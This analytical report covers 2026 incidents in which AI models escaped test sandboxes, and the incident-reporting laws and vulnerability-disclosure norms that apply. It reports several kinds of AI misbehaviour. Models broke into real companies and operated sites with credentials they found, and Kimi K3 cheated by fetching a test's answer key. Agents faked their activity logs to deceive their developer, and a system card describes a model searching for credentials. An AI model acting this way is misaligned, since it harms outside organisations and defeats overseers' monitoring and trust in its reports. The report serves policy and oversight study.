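In the same statement, OpenAI disclosed a second incident, which happened in Irregular's tests. Irregular had told OpenAI about it on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. The incident closely resembles Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident. A fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and an OpenAI model exploited a basic flaw in the real website. The model then operated the site using credentials it had found.

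Meta's disclosure came a day later and gave much less detail. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation". The spokesperson added that the model had exploited a vulnerability at another company. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Meta did not name the model, but The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released in July.

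Accounts differ on whether Meta volunteered the news. Fortune (2026) reported that The Information broke the story on Thursday 6 August and that Meta then confirmed it. Willison's source, SiliconANGLE and a letter to the company from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) date Meta's disclosure to Wednesday 5 August. The earlier date is better supported, but it does not show that Meta volunteered the news, because a spokesperson can confirm a story to one reporter before another publishes it. In the sentences the press quoted, Meta did not say when the intrusion happened, how many runs were involved or when it had found out. According to ComplexDiscovery, The Information also reported that the model had altered the victim's internal environment, a more serious claim that Meta had not confirmed.

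Irregular did not publish *Addressing Recent Incidents* until a Friday in mid-August. According to Irregular, models from several labs had attacked the same real domain, which its engineers had failed to find when they chose the fictional name. Anthropic's evidence may reflect this. Opus 4.7 found accounts such as "ctf@example.com" in the real company's system, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them, though these may have been Anthropic's own, since four of its runs attacked the same company. Readers who counted one victim for each lab's statement may have counted one company several times.

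Irregular went further, writing that all the public disclosures concerned "the same underlying issue", arising from a single evaluation scenario. This does not fit Anthropic's account, in which each of the three July incidents involved a different scenario. Only the Opus 4.7 incident involved the shared name. The incidents all had an open internet connection as a common cause, but they were still separate intrusions. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made the same objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He also complained that an outside reader could not falsify anything in the post.

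His complaint is largely justified. Irregular gave no total and no dates for the intrusions. Its one statistic, that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 "advanced simulations", is hard to use without knowing how many simulations it ran. Irregular said it had no evidence of a breach at its customers, the AI labs, but gave no such assurance about the companies their models had attacked. The Record seems unfair, however, in reporting that Irregular had not said whether affected third parties were warned. Irregular wrote in its post that it ensured they were notified, though it gave no date.

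Irregular said it had timed its post to follow public comments "from all relevant customers". Google, which Irregular had also alerted in late July, did not disclose its own incidents until September. Irregular may not have counted Google as relevant because Google's models had reached different organisations. A reader in August would still have concluded that every affected lab had come forward.

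The companies also disagreed about who was responsible for the open connection. Meta blamed Irregular. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and a correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reflects that version. Irregular wrote that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access and promised to agree more clearly with its customers on each test's set-up. None of them published the instructions or contract terms that would show who was supposed to check the boundary. Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed.

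### A report from someone other than the developer

On 6 August Frontier Security, a research firm that was testing Kimi K3, reported that the model had got out of a test environment. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, may not know when someone is testing it or when a test has gone wrong.

The Next Web (2026) reported that the sandbox had an outbound connection that should have been closed. Kimi K3 found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the test's answer key and read the solution. It did not attack anyone, so the incident was a near miss that involved some cheating.

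The headline of Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026), a Reuters story, suggests a more dramatic escape. The story also says that AISI developed the testing environment. AISI had written Inspect, the free software on which Frontier Security built its test, but had not run the test. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that an AISI spokesperson called the firm's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users were responsible for configuring the tool. Frontier Security maintained that it had not intentionally enabled internet access. Both statements can be true if the cause was a setting that the firm overlooked.

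### Events inside longer documents

Labs also disclose incidents in documents written for another purpose. Anthropic publishes a system card, a long account of a model's testing and behaviour, with each release. Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a sandbox episode as one example of what Anthropic calls reckless behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a guide to the card by hugobowne, defines this as ignoring common sense or explicit safety limits in pursuit of a goal. In another example, the model used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials.

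Specialists could therefore have known by April that Anthropic's models sometimes behaved this way. But Anthropic did not begin reviewing its past evaluations until OpenAI published a standalone account in July. The format may not be the only reason, because OpenAI's incident had a named victim and was far more serious. Still, a lab publishes a system card when the model is ready for release, regardless of when an incident took place, and readers can easily overlook the incident among hundreds of test results.

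Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raises the same difficulty. Section 5.2.5 describes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which the AI commentator Zvi (2026) highlights in his review, *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted another incident entirely. Claude's review of the report, which Anthropic had requested, rated that incident as important and publishable in some form, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Because Anthropic redacted the incident rather than leaving it out, readers at least know it exists.

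### Dates of detection, notification and publication

Incidents often took much longer to detect than to publish. Anthropic published its first three incidents within a week of finding them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the January intrusion for about seven months.

| Case (2026) | When it happened | Detection | Notification | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
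| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | Irregular and affected organisations, 27 July (one not reached by 30 July) | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Affected party, by 9 September | 9 September |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub, before publication; OpenAI, 3 August | 4 August |
| OpenAI models at Irregular | Not given | By 29 July | OpenAI, 29 July; affected parties, by 4 August | 4 August |
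| Meta model at Irregular | Not given | Not given | Meta, late July | 5 August |
| Google model at Irregular | May | By late July | Google, late July; affected organisations, date not given | September |
| Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | Not given | Not given | No affected party reported | 6 August |
| Anthropic, milder events | Not given | Not given | Government agencies, by 9 October | 9 October |

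## What does the law already require labs to report, and how fast?

US law probably didn't require most of the accounts that labs published in the summer of 2026. In July, the only US reporting law in force for frontier AI developers was California's, and an official at the agency that receives the reports later said that the Hugging Face intrusion didn't meet the reporting threshold. The European Union's rules are broader and may well have required a report within five days. Data-breach and cybersecurity laws also applied, but they mostly bind the organisation that was hacked rather than the one whose agent did the hacking.

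### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

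Any of the following is a critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

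"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

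A developer therefore doesn't have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless someone is hurt as a result. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader definition that also includes thefts of weights that lead to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the act protects, but it doesn't affect what the company must report.

The report can be very short. Cal OES has to ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to identify the affected party, explain the cause or describe a fix. It may amend the report if it learns more, but SB 53 does not require it to. The affected party may need the information most, but the act does not require the developer to warn them.

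Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal, which members of the public can also use. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. Only a few companies train models this large, so Cal OES may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

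The Legislature justified the exemption by saying that releasing incident reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a sound reason to withhold details of an unpatched flaw, but the exemption has no end date, so it still applies in full after the vendor has fixed the flaw.

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but face no penalty. The larger developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months.

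Two other provisions could apply even when an incident is not reportable. First, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that voluntarily publishes an account of a containment failure could therefore break the law if the account is misleading about catastrophic risk. Second, large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, which have to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

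### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions of a critical safety incident and of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

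The main difference is timing. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the current law, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. A lab therefore cannot gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. It could still gain some by not investigating an early warning, because it might then not learn enough to form that belief.

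New York keeps California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger and also exempts the reports from public records requests. The first annual summary is due in 2028 and must include any changes to the law the office recommends. Penalties for large developers rise to $3 million after a first violation. New York's office may also share companies' internal risk assessments with other government bodies, whereas SB 53's sharing provision mentions only incident reports and whistleblower reports.

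Illinois adopted a similar law on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a 72-hour deadline for reporting to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and again a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. Most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives a date of 1 January 2028 that could be read as covering incident reports too, but that date more likely applies to the safety frameworks and audits.

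All three states put the reporting duty on the model's developer. Irregular, the contractor whose test environment was open to the internet, would not have had to report, and neither would AISI. A developer must report incidents involving its own models wherever they happen, but it may depend on a contractor to tell it about them.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine a provider for ignoring it until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure.

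The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. This threshold is much lower than California's, since a single death or one badly damaged business could be enough. However, the list does not include cyberattacks.

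The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to demonstrate compliance, does mention them. Its deadlines run from the day a signatory learns that its model was involved, and they also apply if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model was a cause. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. It has ten days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The deadline may be shorter for breaches than for deaths because a breach is more likely to be ongoing.

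The first report can be incomplete. Signatories then update it at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report covers the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the root cause, and any related pattern of near misses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta declined, so it has to meet the Act's general duty but not these deadlines.

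The AI Office does not automatically publish what it receives, but the Commission may share it with governments outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests that US officials could learn about American labs this way.

### Duties that fall on the victim

When an agent breaks into a company, most of the older reporting laws apply to that company, as they would after a human attack. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people concerned without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring notice to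 the authority only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. California gives businesses 30 days to notify residents whose sensitive data an intruder has taken.

The EU's NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. After a significant incident, they must send a national authority or response team an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. An incident can count as significant if it could have caused severe disruption or considerable damage to others, even if it did not. NIS2 also lets organisations report near misses voluntarily. The American AI laws do not mention voluntary reporting of near misses.

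Companies listed in the United States must disclose a material cybersecurity incident in a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and they may not delay that decision unreasonably. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face were all privately held in July. Meta is listed, but the rule covers incidents that endanger a company's own systems or information, so an attack by Meta's model on somebody else's network would not by itself require a filing. The rule could have applied if agents had spread through Meta's internal systems as OpenAI's did through its own.

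A 2022 US law will require companies in critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final rule, and moved its target to May 2026.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required software makers to warn a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. The rule took effect too late to cover the flaw in JFrog's Artifactory. It also defines active exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", and a maker might argue that an AI agent trying to pass a test is not one.

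Nearly all of these deadlines depend on the victim knowing about the intrusion. The first two organisations Anthropic reached did not know, so their deadlines could only start when Anthropic told them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the lab may hold the record needed to establish what happened, but may not look at it unless something outside the lab prompts a review. That affects whether victims can tell that a breach occurred and when they must notify others. If Anthropic had not searched its transcripts, the deadlines might never have started.

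### Federal commitments and bills

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November in *What's In A Name?*.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

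None of these deadlines is for reporting incidents. The control standards could include a reporting procedure, and an auditor might find incidents that a lab had not disclosed. The text of a separate voluntary framework for reviewing models before release was not public in September, when advocacy groups were asking the White House to publish it.

Members of Congress proposed the first bills within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model after a loss of control. Another bipartisan House bill would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Shortly before the disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had proposed that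 the National Security Agency test such models before release.

As Reuters describes them, these proposals cover stopping, auditing and testing models, but not reporting incidents. The Kill Switch Act seems to need a reporting duty to work well. Homeland Security could hardly have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, because nobody outside the company knew whose they were until 20 July, a day after OpenAI ended the runs.

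By September three senators, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, thought the chance of passing anything before the November election might be remote. Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. Neither bill had become law at that point. Senator Josh Hawley did give OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions about the breach, but that deadline came from a letter announcing a subcommittee investigation, not legislation.

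A federal reporting rule could quickly become the main one, because California and New York both allow their agencies to accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to their own.

### Was the July intrusion reportable?

California is the only state whose law could have applied in July, and three of its four kinds of incident are easy to rule out. The categories for theft of weights and loss of control both require a death or injury, and nobody has reported one, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents for several days. The catastrophic-risk category fits the type of event well, a cyberattack carried out without human oversight by agents evading their developer's control, but no published account suggests damage anywhere near the required $1 billion.

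That leaves deception, and every part of that definition has to be met.

To meet the law's deception requirement, the agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena noted that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later reported that the outside review by METR and Redwood had found that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Hugging Face had also described decoy activity during the attack, but any deception there was aimed at Hugging Face, and the law only covers deception of the developer.

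To fit the law's wording, the deception must also have been used to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The agents subverted a control when they took over the package service, but they did so largely by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously deceptive. Falsified logs fit the wording better if they helped the agents avoid detection.

The exception for evaluations probably does not exclude this case. It applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", where the behavior is the deception. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that it was designed with an attack on a real company in mind. The exception is sensible because a lab that deliberately tests whether a model will deceive its overseers should not have to file a report each time the model does so. Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering incidents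 "outside of an evaluation", which makes the exception sound much wider than it is.

Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest part to satisfy, because the intrusion caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of the scale of disaster the law describes. But this part of the definition is about risk, and an event that does little harm can still reveal a serious risk. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the improvised message board and 700 joined the attack. If agents can coordinate in those numbers and break into a company without human help, they could presumably do far more damage to a different target. However, SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring an increase, and one could argue that almost any improvement in a model's hacking ability raises the risk.

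Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, had already reached the same conclusion about all three state laws. Arnold and Llerena are less certain, saying it was "arguably" not reportable. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI's technical report and the outside review came out, so he may not have known about the falsified logs. With that evidence, OpenAI could have made an equally respectable case for or against filing under the deception category, and the developer is the first to decide whether to file.

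Anthropic's July cases are clearer because Anthropic has not reported that its models deceived it. Even the most serious, the intrusion by Claude Opus 4.7, therefore looks less reportable than OpenAI's.

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable, since an ordinary phishing attack on a lab has little to do with the safety of its models. Arnold and Llerena object that developers may need an investigation to establish deception or increased risk, when a report is meant to reveal such facts. Their objection is stronger, especially when the report takes only a few lines.

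On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Its proposed trigger is conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the break-in at Hugging Face and, because of the word "could", probably some failed attempts. It would not cover agents taking over a lab's own research cluster, because there is no third party, or the posts on the German wiki, because anyone could edit those pages.

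SB 53 provides for annual recommendations on updating its definitions of which models and developers the law applies to. These recommendations don't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so changing that would probably take new legislation. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). He also signed bills on independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, still listed getting the government enough information on serious incidents as something California needed to do.

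The case for reporting is much stronger under the EU's Code. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The break-in reached production systems and private data, so it very likely counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, and a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. OpenAI could object that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. That might exclude its unreleased prototype, but not GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale in the EU. OpenAI could also argue that the Code cannot extend the Act's own list of serious incidents, which does not include cyberattacks. No regulator or court has publicly settled either point.

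### What labs have filed

The only confirmed filing about any of these events is OpenAI's report to the European Commission about the German wiki incident. The date of that report isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it before or after Reuters published the story. Public information also doesn't show whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office.

California's record is even harder to interpret. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" and that none of the frontier companies had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. The reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether any exist. Even if none do, labs could be ignoring the law, or nothing may have qualified.

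| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient | Clock | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Cal OES; a public safety authority if danger is imminent | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if danger is imminent | No; anonymised annual report from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer | Same definition | Department of Financial Services; a public safety authority if danger is imminent | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | No; anonymised annual report from 2028 |
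| Illinois SB 315, probably from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer | Same definition | Emergency management agency and attorney general; a public safety authority if danger is imminent | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Report goes to the state |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | Without undue delay | Not automatically |
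| EU Code of Practice | Signatories | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness, by type | Not automatically |
| GDPR | Organisation controlling the data | Personal-data breach | Data protection authority; affected people if risk is high | 72 hours from awareness; affected people without undue delay | Not automatically |
| California breach law | Business holding the data | Theft of sensitive personal data | Affected residents; attorney general if more than 500 | 30 days from discovery; attorney general within 15 days after that notice | Attorney general posts the larger notices |
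| NIS2 | Organisations in covered sectors | Significant incident | National authority or response team | 24 hours, 72 hours, then about a month | If the authority decides so |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Software maker | Actively exploited flaw | National response team and EU cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix | Not automatically |
| SEC rule | Listed company | Material cybersecurity incident | SEC | Four business days from finding it material | Yes |
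| US critical-infrastructure law, once the final rule takes effect | Covered companies | Substantial cyber incident | CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief | No |

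## What do software security's disclosure deadlines and embargoes teach?

Laws on incident reporting mostly set deadlines for telling a government. They leave open how long a company may keep technical details from everyone else. People in software security have dealt with that question for decades, because anyone who finds a serious flaw has to decide whom to tell before a fix exists.

### From finder to advisory

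In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder of a flaw, often an outside researcher, reports it privately to the product's vendor. The vendor checks that the flaw is real, judges how serious it is, and writes and tests a fix. On an agreed date, the vendor releases the fix, and the vendor, the finder or both publish an advisory that tells users which versions have the flaw and what to do.

A finder can also bring in a coordinator, for example when a vendor doesn't answer or when many vendors use the same faulty component. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify the report and decide whether to take the case. They may turn down a valid report for lack of time. If they take the case, they contact the vendor and start planning publication.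 CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the whole process as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one.

Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told US senators that disclosure between one researcher and one vendor is "largely a solved problem", but he considered cases with many vendors unsolved (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018).

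### Full disclosure and secrecy

This process is a compromise between two older positions. Supporters of full disclosure would publish every detail of a flaw as soon as someone finds it. Their opponents would keep the flaw secret until the vendor has a fix, however long that takes.

The best argument for secrecy is that attackers can act on news of a flaw at once, while users of a product with no fix can often do little except switch it off. As Manion put it, warning the public without also providing a defence gives adversaries an advantage.

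Supporters of full disclosure answer that attackers may already know about the flaw, and that a vendor has little reason to hurry while nobody outside can complain. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has evidence for the second point. For more than a decade before the team set deadlines, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date, a practice the team calls "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". (CERT/CC uses the same term for a process with a deadline.) Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. After the team introduced deadlines, one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, although a single vendor is weak evidence.

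A deadline sets an end date for secrecy that the vendor does not control. It also gives impatient researchers an alternative to publishing at once. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says that, without a responsible way to publish, people who discover flaws often feel they have no choice but to go public to pressure the vendor.

Vendors have objected to strict deadlines. The Verge's *Google gives developers more time to fix security flaws* reports that Google published a flaw in Windows 8.1 two days before Microsoft was due to fix it. Microsoft called this a "gotcha" and said its customers would suffer. The objection was reasonable, because two more days of secrecy would have harmed the public very little. A month later, in February 2015, Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a fix nearly ready.

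By July 2025, Google Project Zero had reported 1,927 flaws under that arrangement. Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The team published the remaining 60, about 3%, without a fix. The deadline therefore works mainly as a threat to publish, which the team rarely has to carry out.

### How long secrecy lasts

CERT/CC (2000) set a disclosure deadline of 45 days, whether or not a fix exists, and still uses it. The period runs from its first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor can't gain time by ignoring the message. CERT/CC thinks this deadline is already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter one wouldn't help. It publishes sooner if attackers are exploiting the flaw, and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

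Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users have time to install the fix. A fix on day 47 means publication on day 77. If there is no fix by day 90 and none is imminent, the team publishes then. The team limits the wait after a fix to 30 days because attackers study the fix and quickly work out what was wrong. Most defenders lack the resources for that much analysis, so they need somebody to explain the flaw.

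In July 2025 Google Project Zero began announcing flaws within about a week of reporting them to vendors. Each notice names the vendor and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but withholds technical details. Willis (2025) explained that a fix often has to pass through several companies. A chip maker may have one ready months before a phone maker builds it into an update, and the phone maker may not know to look for it. Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The team was still doing this in November 2026, when its *Reporting Transparency* listed a flaw in Apple's macOS frameworks that it had reported on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

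Groups that share a secret among many members allow much less time. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the rules for a private mailing list that warns the makers of 20 versions of Linux, including Red Hat, Debian and Ubuntu. The maximum embargo is 14 days, and less than seven is preferred. Openwall counted 139 reports from January to October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. The longest lasted almost 58 days, despite the 14-day maximum.

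The limit is short because secrets are hard to keep. Johannes Segitz, a former list member at the Linux company SUSE, accepted that reason but still saw the 14-day rule as the list's main problem. *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (Solar Designer, 2023) quotes his comment that people work around the list by sharing the information elsewhere first. A very short limit can therefore lead people to share the secret in groups that have no rules.

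When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, Google shortens its disclosure deadline from 90 days to seven. Google argues that attackers compromise more devices and accounts each day that such a flaw stays secret and unfixed.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

A 90-day embargo makes most sense if the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw. AI has weakened that assumption. In May 2026, Linux developers added guidance on AI to their instructions for reporting flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, as Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reported. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells anyone who found a flaw with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find the same flaw, often on the same day. It still advises against publishing the reproducer, the code that triggers the flaw,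 which maintainers can ask for privately.

Other projects shortened their embargoes without abolishing them. In April 2026 CPANSec, a security group for the programming language Perl, cut its default from 28 days to 14, though authors can ask for more time. It argued that users need to know how to protect themselves whether or not a fix exists. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from August onward. It called the kernel's policy "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers. GNOME thought a shorter deadline would have suited it even without the increase in AI-generated reports.

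AI also creates an argument for longer deadlines, because maintainers with more flaws to fix need more time for each one. Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large open-source projects, described processes "bursting at the seams" from the volume of reports in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). But extra time protects users less if other people are finding the same flaws, and the projects that changed their limits mostly gave more weight to that risk. Google Project Zero has kept its 90-day deadline.

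| Organisation | Usual limit on secrecy | When the period starts |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | First attempt to contact the vendor |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a timely fix; 7 days instead of 90 if under attack | Report to the vendor |
| Openwall's Linux list | 14 days | First message to the list |
| Linux kernel developers | 7 days, exceptionally 14; none if AI found the flaw | Start of the fix's release |
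| CPANSec | 14 days, was 28 | First contact with the author |
| GNOME | 30 days, was 90 | Report to GNOME |

### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

The embargo on Spectre and Meltdown required many companies to keep a shared secret for months. These flaws in the design of modern processors could let one program read another's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. The processor makers learned of them in June 2017. Google Project Zero, which had helped discover the flaws, extended its usual deadline and waited 216 days before disclosing them. This was one of only ten extensions in about 2,100 cases.

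Intel, AMD and Arm had to know about Meltdown and Spectre because their processors were at fault. Microsoft, Apple and Google had to know because a fix also required changes to operating systems. The large cloud companies had a particular interest because their customers share machines. Smaller projects heard late or not at all. FreeBSD's *About the Meltdown and Spectre attacks* dates the project's warning to late December 2017. In *Spectre & Meltdown*, a mailing-list contributor named Warner recalled that developers of Linux, Windows and Mac systems had heard in early November, while developers of several smaller systems heard only on release.

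The companies did not tell CERT/CC or the US government about Spectre and Meltdown in advance. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reports that Intel first alerted a group of customers that included Chinese companies. Senator John Thune named Huawei as one of the Chinese manufacturers that had early notice, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*. He conceded that the early notice was "perhaps necessary", since a manufacturer can't prepare a remedy for a flaw it doesn't know about.

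The embargo lasted about six months. The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018) recounts that researchers in Graz, Austria, unaware of the embargo, finished their own attack and emailed Intel on 3 December 2017, then waited nine days to hear that Intel already knew. Meanwhile, Linux developers were applying patches in public. Willison (2018), in *How the industry-breaking Spectre bug stayed secret for seven months*, quotes an observer who noticed that one change had "all the markings of a security patch". The companies had to publish on 3 January 2018, about a week early.

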